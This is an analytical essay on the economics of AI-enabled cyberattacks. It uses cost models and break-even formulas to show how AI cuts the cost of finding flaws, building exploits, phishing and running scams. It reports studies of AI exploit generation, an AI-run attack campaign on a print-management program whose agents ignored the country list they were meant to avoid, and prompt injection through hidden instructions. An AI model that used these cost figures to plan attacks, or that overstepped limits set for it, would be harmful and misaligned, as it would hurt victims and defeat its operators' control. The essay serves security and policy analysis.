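# Cost asymmetries between attackers and defenders in AI-enabled security threats

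## Why computer security is an economic problem

Computer security is the work of protecting computers, and the data and services that depend on them, from people who want to steal, spy, extort or disrupt. Much of that work is technical, such as encrypting data, checking who is logging in, and finding and repairing flaws in programs. Both defending and attacking cost money. Security economics studies who spends that money, who loses when too little is spent on defense, and why those are often different people.

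Artificial intelligence (AI) has made computer systems cheaper to attack and cheaper to defend, though seldom by the same amount or for the same people. The AI systems that matter most here are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then write prose and computer code, and agents, which use such a model to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. This raises the question of who bears the costs, and whether laws, contracts or industry rules can move them to someone able to prevent the harm. The question is older than AI, and an early answer came from cash machines.

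### Who guards and who loses

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) draws on a survey of cash-machine fraud to compare how countries handled disputed withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) attributes this to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays for the accident. Staff at British banks knew that customer complaints would not be taken seriously, so they grew careless. The comparison covers only a few countries, which differ in more than their rules of proof, so it can't establish the cause, but spending alone would predict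 the opposite pattern.

Anderson and Moore concluded from cases like this that a system is especially likely to fail when the people protecting it do not suffer from the failure. A research community soon formed around the idea. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson recalls going to Berkeley in 2001 and 2002 to work with the economist Hal Varian, and then helping to organise the subject's first workshop in June 2002.

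### Spillovers, hidden quality and the price of the next copy

An externality is a cost of someone's choice that falls on others who had no say in it. A driver who joins a busy road slows everyone behind them, but considers only their own delay when deciding whether to drive. Insecure computers also impose costs on people other than their owners. In early 2000 attackers took control of many ordinary machines and used them to flood prominent websites with traffic. Varian observed, and Anderson repeated, that a computer owner might happily pay $100 to protect their own machine but refuse to pay $1 to stop strangers using it against Amazon or Microsoft.

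Losses can be far larger when the weak point is a supplier. In *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage*, Khalid describes NotPetya, a destructive program that attackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017 and spread through an update to popular accounting software. It halted port operations at the shipping company Maersk and cut the drug maker Merck off from manufacturing systems. A White House assessment put the total damage above $10 billion. Khalid infers that the accounting vendor had weighed only its own costs and benefits, and it clearly had much less at stake than everyone else combined.

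How much one party's neglect hurts the others depends on how their efforts combine. Anderson and Moore compare computer systems to a medieval city. If each family guards its own stretch of wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest family, but in a war of attrition it depends on everyone's combined effort. Writing a program is like guarding the wall, because one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, while testing it is like the war of attrition. When safety depends on the least careful person, adding people reduces it. This matters for modern software, which contains code written by many strangers.

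Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows something the other side cannot check. The standard example, from the economist George Akerlof, is the used car market. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers likewise cannot tell secure products from insecure ones, and Anderson and Moore add that in many cases the vendor does not know how secure its own product is either. A company that spends an extra year on security therefore cannot demonstrate the improvement to customers, whereas they can easily see new features and an early release.

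Security certificates have a poor record. Anderson argued that under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays the evaluator and so has an incentive to shop around for an easy one. Anderson and Moore cite Edelman's figures showing that about 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor.

A fixed cost is what a producer pays before making the first unit, and a marginal cost is what each additional unit adds. Software is an extreme case of high fixed costs and low marginal costs, because the first copy may cost millions and the next almost nothing. Users also prefer software that others already use and find switching expensive, so these markets tend to end up with one dominant firm. Anderson concluded that shipping early and fixing problems later is perfectly rational for a company competing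 to become that firm.

Attacks have a similar cost structure. Finding a flaw and building an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to cause harm or take something, is mostly a fixed cost, and trying the exploit on another thousand machines with the same software adds little. The owners of those thousand machines must each install the repair and check that nothing else breaks. (How much a target must hold before an attack pays, its break-even value, depends on both kinds of cost.)

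### One piece of code, from model to dentist

In a hypothetical case, a programmer at a company that sells appointment software to dental practices asks an AI coding tool for a feature that reads scanned insurance forms.

The tool relies on a model provider, the company that trains an AI model and offers it to others. The code it produces may well contain a weakness. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of samples from AI models failed security checks, and newer and larger models did no better. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported slow progress by October 2026, with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 at the top of the ranking. A failed check does not always make a break-in possible, because an attacker must also be able to reach the weakness.

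The new code uses an existing package to read the scans. The tool installs this package from a registry, a public catalogue from which people or AI agents install software packages, models or agent skills (sets of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to perform a task). The package is open source, so anyone may use and change it for free. Maintainers, the people or teams who look after such packages, are often unpaid.

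*Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a warning from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, that current funding for the registries cannot keep up with rising infrastructure and security costs. OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) announces that large companies have committed to help. The outlook is worse for maintainers. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) relays a warning that AI coding tools create extra review work for projects that often lack reliable funding. The essay *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* (2026) blames the funding failure on thirty years of voluntary schemes, and notes that companies already pay firms at the registry layer.

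AI-written code also reaches the dental software by this route. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) reports that, in the projects behind the most-depended-on open-source packages, the share of code changes with an explicit AI marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The true share is higher because the count excludes AI use that programmers did not declare.

The appointment company is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own product or operations. It is the last party that can read the code before it runs, but its programmers may not do so. *Securing AI-Generated Code* summarises research that found developers over-trust AI output, skip critical review, and rate AI-written code as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary. So the used-car problem now arises inside the firm that makes the product.

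The last party is the user, the person or small organisation that relies on the deployed system, which here is the dental practice. It cannot inspect the model, the package or the code. If a thief copies the patient records, the practice has to deal with the patients, who had no part in any of these choices.

Who bears the loss depends first on contracts, which shift it away from the model provider. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently give customers both rights in the code and responsibility for its correctness. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Replit, an online coding service, requires customers to cover any loss it suffers from their use of the platform. OpenAI offers business customers some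 protection against claims over its models' output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) similarly concludes that a firm bears the full consequences when its custom-built software fails, and that the vendors of its AI tools disclaim responsibility for the code.

One argument for this arrangement is that the deployer knows what the software is for and, unlike the model provider, can test it in place. Treude accepts that the terms made sense while a person checked each suggestion, but doubts that they still fit agents that plan and carry out large changes with little supervision, because a duty to check does little good when there is too much to check. Lawyers would ask which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost (the "cheapest cost avoider"), but the contracts do not use that test.

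### Attack tool, defence tool, new weakness

AI affects these costs in more than one way. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (US National Academies, 2026) distinguishes AI as a tool for attack, a tool for defence, and a target. The third is part of a wider role, AI as a source of new weaknesses, which also includes flaws in the code that models write.

AI helps attackers find flaws, build exploits and write deceptive messages faster. It can also help defenders find and repair the same flaws. But defenders must also confirm that alerts are real, coordinate several teams and install repairs without breaking anything, and the National Academies judge this work harder to speed up. They expect attackers to gain in the near term, while defenders may gain later because they can watch their own systems continuously. This is expert judgement, and the National Academies acknowledge that there is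 no widely accepted way to measure such capabilities. Arguments alone will not settle the question either, since *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders.

An old example of Anderson's helps to show how both halves of that forecast could be right. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and a tester takes a billion hours on average to hit any particular one. Paddy, a part-time attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, commands 10 million hours and finds about 10,000, yet the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is only 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what his own inputs give. His point survives the correction and even gains from it.)

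Now let AI multiply both men's hours by the same factor. If testers hit bugs at random, the results for one year are these:

| Hours multiplied by | Bugs Paddy finds | Chance that Brian has found a given bug | Paddy's bugs that Brian missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | fewer than 1 |

Cheaper testing helps the attacker at first, but it helps the defender, Brian, once he has found nearly all the bugs. The calculation assumes that Brian fixes every bug he finds, that all bugs are equally hard to find, and that nobody adds new ones.

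AI casts the most doubt on the assumption that no new bugs appear. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that AI generated about half of new code at Google by early 2026. On GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, Amplifying (2026) found signs of an AI agent in 17.8% of 1,990 recent proposed changes. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects and attributed them to the AI models those projects share. If they are right, an attacker can spread the fixed cost of one exploit over many more targets. But their evidence is weaker than it looks, because on test data their detector mistook roughly 29% of human-written files for AI output, more than the 25% of Java files they report as AI-generated.

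AI systems also have their own weaknesses. Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an agent may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document it reads.

When the field began, people already disagreed about whether rules could shift any of these costs. Varian wanted the operators of the networks that the traffic came from to bear the cost of the 2000 attacks, since they could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves. The National Academies likewise conclude from the early internet that regulation, markets and institutional norms have to align incentives with security. But Anderson, a leading advocate of better incentives, expected businesses and governments to create two perverse incentives for every one that regulators removed.

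## When an attack is worth its cost, and how AI changes that

Criminals who attack computers for money have to cover their costs like any other business. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, reduce their choice of target to one line:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit

The profit per victim already excludes the cost of collecting it, such as the cost of negotiating a ransom. The equation leaves out spies, governments and people who attack for fun or a cause, and it treats an attacker's time as money. Carlini and colleagues call it a toy model, but it accounts for two patterns in cybercrime.

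Attackers tend to target popular software, even though it is the best defended, because most of an exploit's cost is fixed and can be spread over many users. Suppose, using invented prices, that a criminal takes an average of 10 cents from each user. A $100,000 exploit for a program with 10 million users brings in $1 million, for a profit of $900,000. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break, but not a thousand times easier. If its exploit costs $5,000, the criminal takes in $1,000 and loses $4,000, and would break even only if each user were worth 50 cents. Honest researchers also avoid rare software, because small projects seldom pay bug bounties and finding their flaws earns little recognition. As a result, many simple flaws in rare software have remained unfixed.

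Attackers also tend to demand the same thing from everyone. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, and since nearly everyone wants their files back, the same program works against nearly everyone. Many victims have something they would pay more to keep private, but finding it by reading a million strangers' messages would take too much labour. Attackers have therefore had to choose between attacking many people crudely and attacking a few carefully.

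Language models can do both jobs cheaply. If AI cuts the cost of the smaller exploit in the example from $5,000 to $100, the attacker goes from losing $4,000 to making $900, even though the program and its users haven't changed.

### Rare software and tailored extortion

Carlini and colleagues tested the first half of this on browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser. They had a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, look for flaws in the code of 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them severe. They also wrote to the developers, and one replied. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. That is at least 9 cents per user, before the cost of checking the results and building an exploit, and the researchers judged that a criminal would not yet find this worthwhile.

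Prices have fallen since. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a tool that looks for four well-known kinds of flaw in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs. Model fees came to about 9 cents per package, or about 5 cents per working exploit, since one package can yield several. The comparison with $90 is loose, because the tool searches for a narrower set of flaws in a different kind of software. Even so, at a few cents per package, an attacker would have little reason to consider how many users a package has.

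For the second half, Carlini and colleagues used the Enron emails, about half a million messages to and from 150 employees of an energy company that collapsed in 2001. They imagined a thief who had already copied the archive and wanted the passwords and card numbers in it. Searching the archive with a conventional scanning tool, the kind companies use to stop leaks, cost $1.50. The tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. The cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100 and found over 600 passwords, with more than 95% of their hits correct.

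Using the model is worthwhile only if the extra passwords and card numbers it finds are worth more than its extra cost. Carlini and colleagues put the break-even value at 40 cents per password and $4.48 per card number, assuming that sorting out false hits costs nothing. That assumption favours the old tool, which produces more of them. But people emailed passwords much more freely in 2002 than they do now, so a modern archive would contain fewer for the model to find. The price of the model probably matters more than either factor. GPT-4o mini did this job better than the original GPT-4 did at launch, for a hundredth of the price, and another hundredfold fall would make the model cheaper than the $1.50 tool.

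Models also reach victims whom the old tools missed. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the number of passwords the conventional tool found fell from roughly 330 to 21, while the number the model found changed by no more than 6% in any language.

Finding a secret worth extorting somebody over was harder. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's messages and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly worked out from clues scattered over many emails that one man was having an affair with a colleague. No other model they tried could do this reliably, and running this one over all 150 mailboxes would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per mailbox. A blackmailer would have to pay for all of them because they can't know beforehand which one holds the secret.

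### The price of a false lead

Carlini and colleagues argue that AI models' mistakes matter little to criminals, because if 10% of attempts fail, revenue falls by 10%. This is true only when a failed attempt takes almost no money or time. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines the opposite case, in which scammers spend hours on each person who seems promising but then pays nothing.

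Herley starts with a population of N people, of whom a fraction d would actually pay. The scammer gains G from each payer and loses C on each person who takes up time and doesn't pay. If the scammer pursues a share *tp* of the payers and a share *fp* of everyone else, the expected return is:

(d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

Pursuing everyone is profitable only when d is greater than C ÷ (G + C), where d is the fraction of people who would pay, G is the gain from each success, and C is the cost of each failure. If one person in a hundred would pay, each success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

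This explains the absurd emails about West African fortunes. On a website that collects scam emails, Herley found that 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. Sending the first email costs next to nothing, but answering replies takes a lot of time. An outlandish story puts off nearly everyone who would otherwise exchange many messages with the scammer before seeing through the scam. A more believable story would attract more victims but make less profit, because the scammer would spend too much time on people who never pay.

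In one of Herley's examples, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and a scammer comparing someone who would pay with someone who would not picks the payer 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, the most profitable plan reaches 82% of the payers. If only one in a hundred would, it reaches 34%, because finding the rest would waste too much time on people who would not pay. If AI handled the conversations and cut the cost of a failure to a tenth, Herley's curve implies that, with one payer in a hundred, the scammer would reach about 80% of payers and start conversations with about one person in six, up from one in sixty. Cheaper conversations therefore increase the number of victims, and increase the number of people bothered even faster. They also weaken the reason for telling an implausible story, which is to put off people who would not pay.

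Personalised phishing, meaning deceptive messages written for one recipient, has already become cheap. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers had five models write such emails from people's public social media posts, at $0.002 to $0.004 each and under a cent in the most expensive setting. Such emails also seem to work. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, in which generic scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, while emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54%.

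By these figures, 100 personalised emails cost at most about 40 cents to write and bring 42 more clicks than generic ones, or roughly a cent per extra click. The prices and click rates come from different models, the groups had only about 25 people each, and a click does not necessarily lead to a theft. Still, the result exceeds an older forecast. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), AI matched human experts in a 2022 model of the threat, with a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about AI's abilities.

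Romance-baiting scams are a harder test because they require long conversations. Scammers build an intimate online friendship over weeks and then steer the victim to a fake investment site. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them survivors of trafficking into guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and chatting with them from scripts. They dropped anyone who seemed poor, doubtful or slow to answer, doing by hand the filtering that Herley describes.

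Gressel and colleagues then had 22 volunteers text for a week with two partners, one human and one secretly an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human partners persuaded four (18%), which suggests that AI can handle the conversation in a scam. However, the two partners recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff with six hours' training, so the gap may not carry over to professional scammers.

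Even so, none of the insiders, who were interviewed in 2025 or earlier, described a scam that ran without people. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for model use. This obstacle looks temporary, since police raids on the compounds make forced labour more expensive and model prices keep falling.

Herley also used the formula to suggest a defence. If false leads hurt scammers, defenders can supply more of them, and AI models make good decoys. In *Game of Phones* (2026), the most effective model beat phone scammers in about 60% of contests and kept them talking for 42 turns on average. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) predicts that scammers will respond by automating the screening, and that both sides will then keep improving their agents. Automation would weaken the defence, because a decoy does harm by wasting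 the scammer's time, and 42 turns of a machine's time are worth very little. Decoys would work best if they lasted until the final stage, because Gressel's insiders said that syndicates still have their most skilled people take the money.

### A scan that made $109 per flaw

The studies so far measure attackers' costs much better than their gains. Researchers can measure both for attacks on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that hold and move money without human involvement. Their code is often public, and someone who finds a flaw can sometimes withdraw the funds directly, so researchers can measure how much a flaw is worth by carrying out the theft on a simulated copy of the ledger.

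On 3 October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used AI to look for exploitable flaws in smart contracts that had no known flaws. They started from 9.4 million contracts that had appeared on one blockchain over six months and kept the 2,849 that were actively traded tokens with published code and at least $1,000 available to trade. One pass over all 2,849 with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two exploitable flaws worth $3,694 together.

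The cost per flaw was therefore $1,738 and the average revenue $1,847, a profit of $109 per flaw. The incidence rate, the share of examined targets with an exploitable flaw, was 2 in 2,849, or about 0.07%, counting only the flaws the model found. Dividing the $1.22 by that rate gives the $1,738 again, which is the break-even value of a flawed contract. (Defenders have a break-even value too, and it can be much higher.)

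A margin this thin reacts strongly to any change:

| Case | Cost per flaw | Revenue per flaw | Profit per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | $1,738 | $1,847 | $109 |
| Scanning costs half as much | $869 | $1,847 | $978 |
| Scan finds only the larger flaw | $3,476 | about $2,500 | about −$1,000 |
| Scan finds only the smaller flaw | $3,476 | about $1,200 | about −$2,300 |

Halving the cost would multiply the profit by nine, and missing either flaw would turn it into a loss. So with only two finds, the study can show that such a scan might be profitable, but not how much one would normally earn.

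Revenue from attacks is also very uneven. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built a separate benchmark of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed. Among the most recent cases, which the models could not have read about in training, the models together exploited 19 contracts, and two of those supplied 92% of the money. An attacker's income from scanning would probably look similar, with small amounts for long periods and an occasional large one. This unevenness also weakens the study's most striking trend, a doubling of simulated revenue every 1.3 months, since one or two rich contracts can move the total.

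Other simplifications make the attack look more profitable than it would be in practice. The simulated thief began with a million units of the blockchain's currency to trade with, which few real thieves have. The $3,476 covers only model use, not wages, laundering or the risk of arrest. Other people were also hunting for the same money, and when several attackers can afford the same scan, only the first one gets paid. Somebody with good intentions rescued the funds exposed by the first flaw, and four days after the model found the second, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

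The study left out some things that would help an attacker. Most of the money went on scans that found nothing, and a better filter would skip contracts that are unlikely to have flaws. The first flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money, so a thief who scanned every week would have done far better than one who scanned once in October. Models have improved too. In OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), which tests agents on 117 known smart-contract flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at draining funds, against 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. If the same ratio held for unknown flaws, the cost per find would halve even at constant prices. That assumption is generous, because the agents were weaker at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

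### What flaws and exploits cost in 2026

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues wrote that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, but that had changed a year later. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a new Anthropic model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found several dozen flaws for under $20,000 in total, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and lets an outsider crash the machine. The run that found that flaw cost under $50. They warn against quoting that figure, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Dividing the total cost by the number of flaws gives a few hundred dollars each.

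Building exploits has also become cheaper. Many real attacks use flaws that the manufacturer has already repaired, because some owners are slow to install the repair, which also shows attackers where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave the same model 21 recent repairs to Windows. For about $2,200, it found how to crash the unrepaired version in 18 cases. For $15,700, it built eight complete exploits, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. In a 2020 analysis they cite, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. The model finished all eight within days, before a typical managed fleet of Windows machines would have received the update.

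Cheaper models have followed. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) measures how many working exploits $1,000 buys on a set of 869 known flaws. It bought about 19 and 9 with two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and about 4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched the core of Windows for flaws without access to the source code. The cheapest, a DeepSeek model, found 19 flaws, and the researchers estimated the bug bounties for them at $68,000, over 300 times the cost of the search. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security firm Xint, tracks the cost of finding one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A $350 search with one model missed the flaw, another model found it in July for $43, and by September finding it cost $4.24. Xint sells automated security testing, so it gains from alarming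 numbers, and it tested the models on a flaw it already knew about.

Dividing each bill by its successes gives the following prices, all for model use alone:

| Result | Source | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of Windows, from a published repair | Xiao, Abbott and colleagues | about $2,000 |
| Crash in Windows, from a published repair | Xiao, Abbott and colleagues | about $120 |
| Exploit for a known flaw, GPT-5.5 | *DoGNAVY-Exploit* | about $240 |
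| Exploit for a known flaw, open-weight models | *DoGNAVY-Exploit* | $53 to $116 |
| New flaw in the Windows core, cheapest model | *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* | $11 |

The range is wide mainly because "success" means different things. For example, turning a Windows crash into full control cost about sixteen times as much as producing the crash. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that even before AI, the private exploit market paid the most for reliable, exclusive tools that worked on current systems without being noticed. An attacker with an $11 flaw would still have to do most of the work of building such a tool.

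Some flaws have remained hard for AI models to find at every budget tested so far. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested models on finding errors in business logic, where a program runs as written but lets someone do something its owner never intended. Seven of ten tasks remained unsolved even with extra time and money, and GPT-6 Astra refused every attempt on policy grounds. Refusals add to an attacker's costs only if no comparable model will do the job.

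Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions that the surge in flaws found after Anthropic's new model may partly reflect the money spent looking for them. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

### From a cheap exploit to a paying attack

An exploit is only part of an attack's cost. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues note that attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* explains why cheaper exploits need not lead to a matching rise in attacks. Once one step is cheap, the next most expensive step limits the number of attacks. Attackers also run out of easy victims, and each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the method and block it. Some gangs hold back for fear of the police. On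 this account, AI should matter most when it makes all of the expensive steps cheap at once.

For a while the field evidence fitted this view. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws AI had found. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck concluded that, for the time being, AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The figure can't settle the matter, because it covers only disclosed flaws, and a criminal who finds a flaw has no reason to disclose it.

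A month later, AI handled nearly every step of a campaign. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) relays an account by GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet attacks. On 31 August one operator set a few hundred agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a print-management program used in schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, obtained a list of targets and broke into the first victim in under four hours. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools.

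This is close to what the equation predicts when labour becomes cheap. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) had warned in May that small firms no longer need to be individually valuable for an automated campaign to target them, and the same is true of schools. The equation omits the operator's risk of arrest, which the agents probably increased by ignoring a list of 28 countries they were supposed to leave alone. The list was probably meant to keep the police in those countries from taking an interest.

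## Why attackers can break even where defenders cannot

A thief and an honest researcher who use the same language model pay the same price to find a flaw in a program. The thief takes whatever the flaw exposes, while the researcher usually gets a bug bounty worth a fraction of that.

Gervais and Zhou (2025) quantify this difference in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*. In their system, A1, a language model reads a smart contract's code, writes an exploit, tests it on a copy of the blockchain and uses the result to improve the next attempt. With six models and up to five attempts per run, A1 produced working exploits for 26 of 36 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2021 and 2025. Gervais and Zhou then calculated who could afford to run such a tool on contracts that nobody had attacked yet.

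### The same tool with different pay

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *V* is the amount an attacker could take from a flawed contract.
- *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the incidence rate.
- *c* is the cost of scanning one contract, which they set at $3.
- *b* is the bounty as a share of V, which they set at 10%.

The defender here is an outsider who scans other people's contracts for bounties. The expected profit from one scan is:

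attacker: (ρ × V ÷ 2) − c

defender: (ρ × b × V ÷ 2) − c

The 2 appears because the two sides are racing, and with the same tool each has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw first. Only the side that finds it first earns anything, because a thief can't use a repaired flaw and nobody pays a bounty for one that a thief has already used.

Setting profit to zero gives break-even values of V = 2c ÷ ρ for the attacker and V = 2c ÷ (b × ρ) for the defender. Suppose one contract in 1,000 is flawed. Finding one flaw then takes 1,000 scans, or $3,000. A rival finds the flaw first half the time, so each flaw that earns money costs $6,000. An attacker therefore breaks even on a flawed contract holding $6,000, while a bounty hunter paid 10% of the contract's value needs one holding $60,000.

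The defender's break-even value is 1 ÷ b times the attacker's, or 10 times when the bounty is 10%. The scan cost, the incidence rate and the factor of 2 cancel in this ratio, so the whole gap comes from the payment rule and cheaper tools don't close it. If a scan cost everybody 30 cents, the break-even values would be $600 for attackers and $6,000 for defenders. Only attackers would profit from scanning contracts between those values.

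Changing who gets what does close the gap:

| Who scans | Share of V gained or saved | Break-even value if 1 contract in 1,000 is flawed | Break-even value if 1 in 10,000 is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 100% | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Bounty hunter | 10% | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Bounty hunter | 50% | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Owner who bears the whole loss | 100% | $6,000 | $60,000 |

An owner who would lose all of V gains as much by preventing the theft as the thief gains by committing it, so both break even at the same value. If the owner scans the contract before release, there is no race yet, so the factor of 2 disappears and the break-even value falls to $3,000. Thefts also tend to cost victims more than they bring thieves, because victims lose business and have to clean up. An owner who would lose $2 for every $1 stolen would break even at $1,500.

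These advantages depend on the owner bearing the loss, but the money in a smart contract often belongs to customers. An owner who would bear a tenth of the loss has the same incentive to look for flaws as a bounty hunter paid 10% of the amount at risk. So b also measures the share of the harm that falls on the party that could prevent it, and liability rules work by changing that share.

Higher bounties can only partly solve the problem, because an owner who paid a 100% bounty would lose as much as in a theft. Gervais and Zhou conclude that either bounties must approach the full value of the exploit or defenders' costs must fall about tenfold. Costs would have to fall for defenders alone. A bounty hunter who paid 30 cents a scan while thieves paid $3 would break even at $6,000, as thieves do.

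The gap also compounds when each side spends its proceeds on more scans. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 scans, which should find about 33 more flawed contracts if 0.1% of contracts are flawed. The bounty for the same flaw pays for 3,300 scans, which should find about three.

### How far the tenfold gap holds

Some of the gap reflects differences in work and risk. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* points out that a bug, a proof that it matters, a complete attack and an accepted repair are different products, so they should fetch different prices. With smart contracts the difference in work is small, because A1 would give attackers and defenders the same working exploit. But a thief must still launder the money and may go to prison. If those burdens halved the theft's value to the attacker, the attacker's break-even value would double to $12,000 and the gap would shrink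 to five times.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models a race to find serious bugs, in which a software vendor pays the bounty if a researcher finds a bug first and the damage if an attacker does. Researchers in the model can also collect bounties for minor bugs, which attackers ignore because they are worth almost nothing to them. The model allows any number of researchers and attackers. In the simpler formulas above, the 2 would become the number of equally equipped rivals, so with ten of them an attacker would need a contract holding $30,000 and a bounty hunter one holding $300,000.

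At the price and incidence rate in the October 2025 scan of smart contracts, the formulas give the average flaw value needed to break even against one equally equipped rival as about $3,500 for an attacker and $35,000 for a bounty hunter paid 10% of a flaw's value. The flaws in that scan were worth only about half the attacker's figure on average, so one such rival would have turned the scan's small profit into a loss.

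Assuming an even race probably overstates defenders' chances. Gervais and Zhou used the timing of 19 past incidents to estimate how often A1 would have produced an exploit before the real attack. With OpenAI's o3-pro, the strongest model they tested, the chance was 46.5% if analysis began as soon as the flaw existed, 27% if it began a day later and 21% if it began a week later. If a slow start left the defender winning only one race in four, the attacker would break even at $4,000 and the bounty hunter at $120,000, thirty times as much.

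The formulas also assume that every scan of a flawed contract succeeds, whereas o3-pro succeeded in 54% of its runs. If both sides succeeded at that rate, independently of each other, the break-even values would rise to about $7,600 and $76,000. The rise is modest because each side also benefits from its rival's misses. The $3 scan cost is a little low, since o3-pro averaged $3.59 per run in the same experiments, and it leaves out the human work of checking results. Gervais and Zhou also state that o3-pro could monitor contracts at a profit even with a month's delay, but they give the required incidence rate as 0.1% in one place and 0.6% in another, so the formulas are a safer guide than that claim.

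### One flaw is enough

The formulas treat each contract on its own. A company has thousands of programs, accounts and devices, and an attacker who gets into one of them may not need the rest. Suppose a company's search has a 99% chance of finding any particular flaw. If its systems contain 100 flaws, the chance of finding all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

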